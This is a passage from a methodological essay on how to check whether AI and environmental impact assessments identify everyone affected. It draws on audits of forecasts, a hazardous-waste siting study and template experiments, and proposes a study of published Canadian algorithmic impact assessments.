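The timing of the check matters too. The Dutch state compensated claimants' children years after it promised money to their parents, so a reference list based on early compensation records would have been much shorter.

Few old AI assessments are available to score, but researchers could have people write new ones for old systems. They would give a team only the documents that existed before launch, ask whom the system might affect, and compare the answer with what happened. The team must not know the outcome, so a famous scandal would be a poor choice. Researchers using a language model would need one whose training data end before the harm became public, because later data may include reports of the case.

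### What audits of environmental forecasts found

Researchers began checking environmental assessments against later events decades ago. In a study published in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), Paul Culhane's team found 1,105 forecasts in 29 US environmental impact statements. About 65% used only words, and fewer than a quarter included a figure for what would happen.

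The team followed up 239 of the forecast impacts, using official records and 120 interviews. It rated 65 as close to the forecast and only 15 as clearly inconsistent with it. Another 64 fell within the range of forecasts that were too vague to be proved wrong.

One of the vague forecasts was that the school system had enough room for the extra children from a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota. The number of pupils at the local school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have been right whether the development added none or doubled the total.

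By contrast, the statement for a housing estate in Virginia asserted that bullets could not possibly overshoot a nearby firing range. This forecast was clear enough to check, and it proved wrong in April 1983, when military police sprayed several houses and gardens with stray bullets.

Like the forecast about the school, an entry such as "the local community" in a list of affected people cannot be shown to be wrong, and a scorer could count almost any later victim as a correct prediction. An entry such as "employees of refused sole traders, who may lose their jobs within a year" is much easier to check. Asking assessors to give a group, a harm and a period for each entry would make later audits far more useful.

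Other countries' audits had similar problems. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 UK projects and could check only 488 of them, or 56%. It rated 79% of those as accurate or nearly accurate. Australia's first national audit, published in 1991, considered only testable numerical predictions. Their accuracy averaged 44%, but only 33% where the impact was worse than expected. The two audits measured accuracy differently, so their figures can't be used to compare British and Australian assessors.

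Culhane's team identified just three impacts that nobody had anticipated, two of them minor and beneficial. This low count isn't good evidence of high recall, because the study wasn't designed to measure recall. The researchers started from the forecasts and checked whether each had come true, which is closer to measuring precision. To find what the statements had left out, they relied on interviews with people familiar with the projects, who may well have had the same blind spots as the assessors. The one harmful unanticipated impact, toxic material stirred up by dredging in Tacoma Harbour, came to light because later studies found that the sediment was toxic.

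An audit of whether an assessment identified the affected people would need to start with people who were harmed and work back to the assessment. It would also need better records than most organisations keep. Culhane's team studied large public projects and still found adequate numerical data for only 53% of the impacts it followed up.

### Moving the boundary

An assessment's results can change completely when the assessor counts different people as affected. Researchers can test for this by keeping the data the same and changing only who counts as affected.

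In *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, Mohai and Saha (2007) used the exact locations of 608 commercial hazardous waste facilities in the United States to compare people living within a mile of one with people living further away. Earlier national studies had mostly compared census tracts or postcode areas that contained a facility with those that didn't. The table shows what share of residents were people of colour, according to the 1990 census.

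| How the researchers defined "near" | Near a facility | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| In the same census tract | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| In a tract with at least half its area within a mile | 46.2% | 24.0% |
| Inside a circle with a one-mile radius, assuming that people are spread evenly across each tract | 43.2% | 24.0% |

The facilities and the census were the same throughout, but the gap grew from about one percentage point to about 20. For poverty, it grew from half a point to more than seven under the definition in the second row.

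Using census tracts to identify who lived near a facility was misleading for two reasons. About half the facilities were within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary, so the older method counted many close neighbours as living elsewhere. Tracts also ranged from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, so some residents of a tract containing a facility lived nowhere near it.

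The new boundary also changed which factors appeared to explain where facilities were. When Mohai and Saha took account of income, jobs and education, the black and Hispanic shares of the population helped predict facility locations with the distance-based methods but not with whole tracts. An official using whole tracts might have concluded that race was unrelated to where facilities were.

A bank could run a similar test on its refusals. Suppose it refuses 1,000 sole traders, 30% of them women. Together, the traders employ 400 people, 60% of them women. If the bank counts only applicants, women are 30% of those affected. If it includes the employees, women are 540 out of 1,400, or 39%. The bank could also compare the list of people affected by the score alone with the list of those affected by the whole lending decision. If the lists differ a lot, the bank should justify its choice.

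This test shows how much depends on the boundary, but not where the boundary should be. Mohai and Saha acknowledge that living near a facility isn't the same as being exposed to its pollution, and a one-mile circle doesn't account for wind. The test also works only for people someone has data on. The census records where people live, but the bank may not know how many employees its applicants have.

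### Comparing methods in an experiment

Researchers could randomly assign teams to use different templates, or to work with or without affected people as members, and then compare the resulting lists. Random assignment would make them more confident that a difference between lists comes from the method and not from the people using it.

Johnson and Heidari's classroom study comes closest to testing these methods. They randomly assigned students to teams of three or four, and each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. The impact assessment templates came from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council and Microsoft.

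The US template was the only one of the three with a question about people under 18, and several students who used it later raised concerns about children. Some students also finished the exercise worried about people who wouldn't use the product, such as workers it might replace, a concern none of them had listed beforehand. The concerns about children suggest that a single question may be enough to get assessors to consider a group, so adding one about linked third parties could help.

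The study can't show which template finds the most affected people. The students listed their top three issues rather than everyone affected, and they had one 80-minute class to do everything. Johnson and Heidari didn't run significance tests because the sample was small. Every team used a template, so some of the new ideas may have come simply from discussing the product with other people.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) compared how vivid and ordinary stories about AI harms affected people who work on AI. Participants who read the vivid stories identified more kinds of harm. Of the six participants who had listed no harms in an earlier task without stories, the five who then read vivid stories all added some, while the one who read ordinary stories did not. The same design would work for counting the affected groups that participants identify.

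A larger experiment would need many teams, because members of a team influence each other and so produce only one independent list. If teams name ten groups on average, with a standard deviation of three, and a better template adds two, researchers would need about 36 teams per template for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Johnson and Heidari's students formed 12 teams at most.

Testing whether adding affected people improves a team is harder. If the baker's employee joins a team, the team will almost certainly name employees, which proves very little. A fairer score would count only the groups the team finds other than each recruit's own. The comparison teams should also have an extra member from outside the organisation, because otherwise any improvement might come from having one more person.

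Recruitment is also a problem, because researchers can invite only members of groups they already know about. Zhou and colleagues tested simulated stakeholders with young chatbot users, but say the simulations have not yet been compared with workshops of highly vulnerable people and specialists. They mention mental health clinicians and social workers, who might know of people too isolated or unwell to attend a workshop.

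An experiment can show that one method finds more affected people than another, but researchers won't notice if both methods miss the same group. They still need a reference list of people who later events showed were affected, or at least an estimate of whom all the teams missed.

### Lists that name everyone

A team can get perfect recall by listing every group it can think of. If a system affects ten groups, a list of 60 that includes all ten has 100% recall but only 17% precision. The entry "everyone" also has perfect recall, but it doesn't help an official decide whom to interview.

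Researchers should therefore report precision alongside recall. They could also limit list length, for example by scoring only the ten groups that a team considers most important. This would show whether a method helps people set priorities. If someone later shortens a list, as Tantalaki did with GPT-4's, researchers should calculate recall before and after the cut.

Precision also has a flaw, because a good assessment can prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose the bank lists the employees of small borrowers, realises that sudden refusals could close their workplaces, and starts offering those borrowers smaller loans. If nobody then loses a job, listing the employees will look like a mistake. Scorers should count a group as correctly named if the organisation changed something to protect it and the harm was plausible without that change.

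Researchers could record whether naming each group made any difference by checking whether the assessment went on to describe a specific harm to the group, whether anyone consulted the group, and whether the organisation changed the system or the rules around it. A method that names 12 groups and leads to changes for four may be better than one that names 40 and leads to none.

Culhane's audit suggests that researchers can trace such changes, at least when the organisation has promised them in writing. His team followed up 35 measures that agencies had said would reduce harm, and rated 22 as close to what the agencies had promised. It is harder to show that the list caused the change. The bank might have been planning smaller loans anyway, so researchers would need dated drafts or meeting minutes from before and after someone named the group.

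### A study of Canadian assessments

Canada is a good place to start because federal departments must publish their assessments. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 in August 2024, and departments have published more since. The Open Government Portal offers many in a machine-readable format as well as PDF. The assessments cover systems as different as facial recognition for passports and the vaccination record check in ArriveCAN, a government app for people entering the country.

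A feasible study could have four stages.

First, two researchers would independently read every published assessment and record each group it names and whether that group consists of clients. They would report how often they disagreed. Culhane's coders initially seemed to disagree on only about 3% of their codes, but a later check of a smaller set found 11.5%. This stage alone would show how many departments named anyone beyond the client.

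Second, the researchers would choose six systems that have been in use for several years and recruit eight new teams for each, or 48 in all. Every team would get a description of its system without the department's answers about impact. All the teams would use Canada's questionnaire, but half, chosen at random, would get a version with one extra question: "Who depends on the client, works for the client or lives with the client, and what could this decision do to them?" With three people per team each working half a day, the teams' work would take 72 person-days.

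Third, other researchers who hadn't seen the lists would compile a reference list for each system from court judgments, complaints, news reports and interviews. They would need to interview people at legal clinics and community organisations as well as officials, to avoid repeating the weakness in Culhane's interviews.

Finally, the researchers would calculate recall and precision for the departments' lists and the new ones. With four teams per version of the questionnaire for each system, they could also measure agreement between teams and estimate how many groups no team had found. They would then repeat the scoring, this time including the effects of the whole decision and not just those of the software. The wider scope matters for the visa system because the immigration department considered only the sorting of applications.

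With 24 teams using each version, the study would probably detect a big improvement from the extra question, of about two and a half groups, but not a much smaller one. If the question helps that much, the Treasury Board could add it to the form at almost no cost.

The Canadian records have some limits. The Government of Canada tells departments to publish the version of the questionnaire they complete just before launch, so the published list of affected people may be better than the one that guided the design. Departments also update their assessments, so researchers would need the original files to avoid crediting a department with a group it added after a complaint.

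The results might not apply to other government AI either. *Bureaucratic Silences* found 409 systems in the federal register, 86% of them for internal use, so the published assessments cover only a small and unusual share. Some of the six systems may have left almost no public trace of harm. For these systems, the researchers could still report agreement and the effect of the extra question, but they should leave recall blank, because a lack of complaints may mean either that a system is harmless or that the people it harmed never found out it existed.
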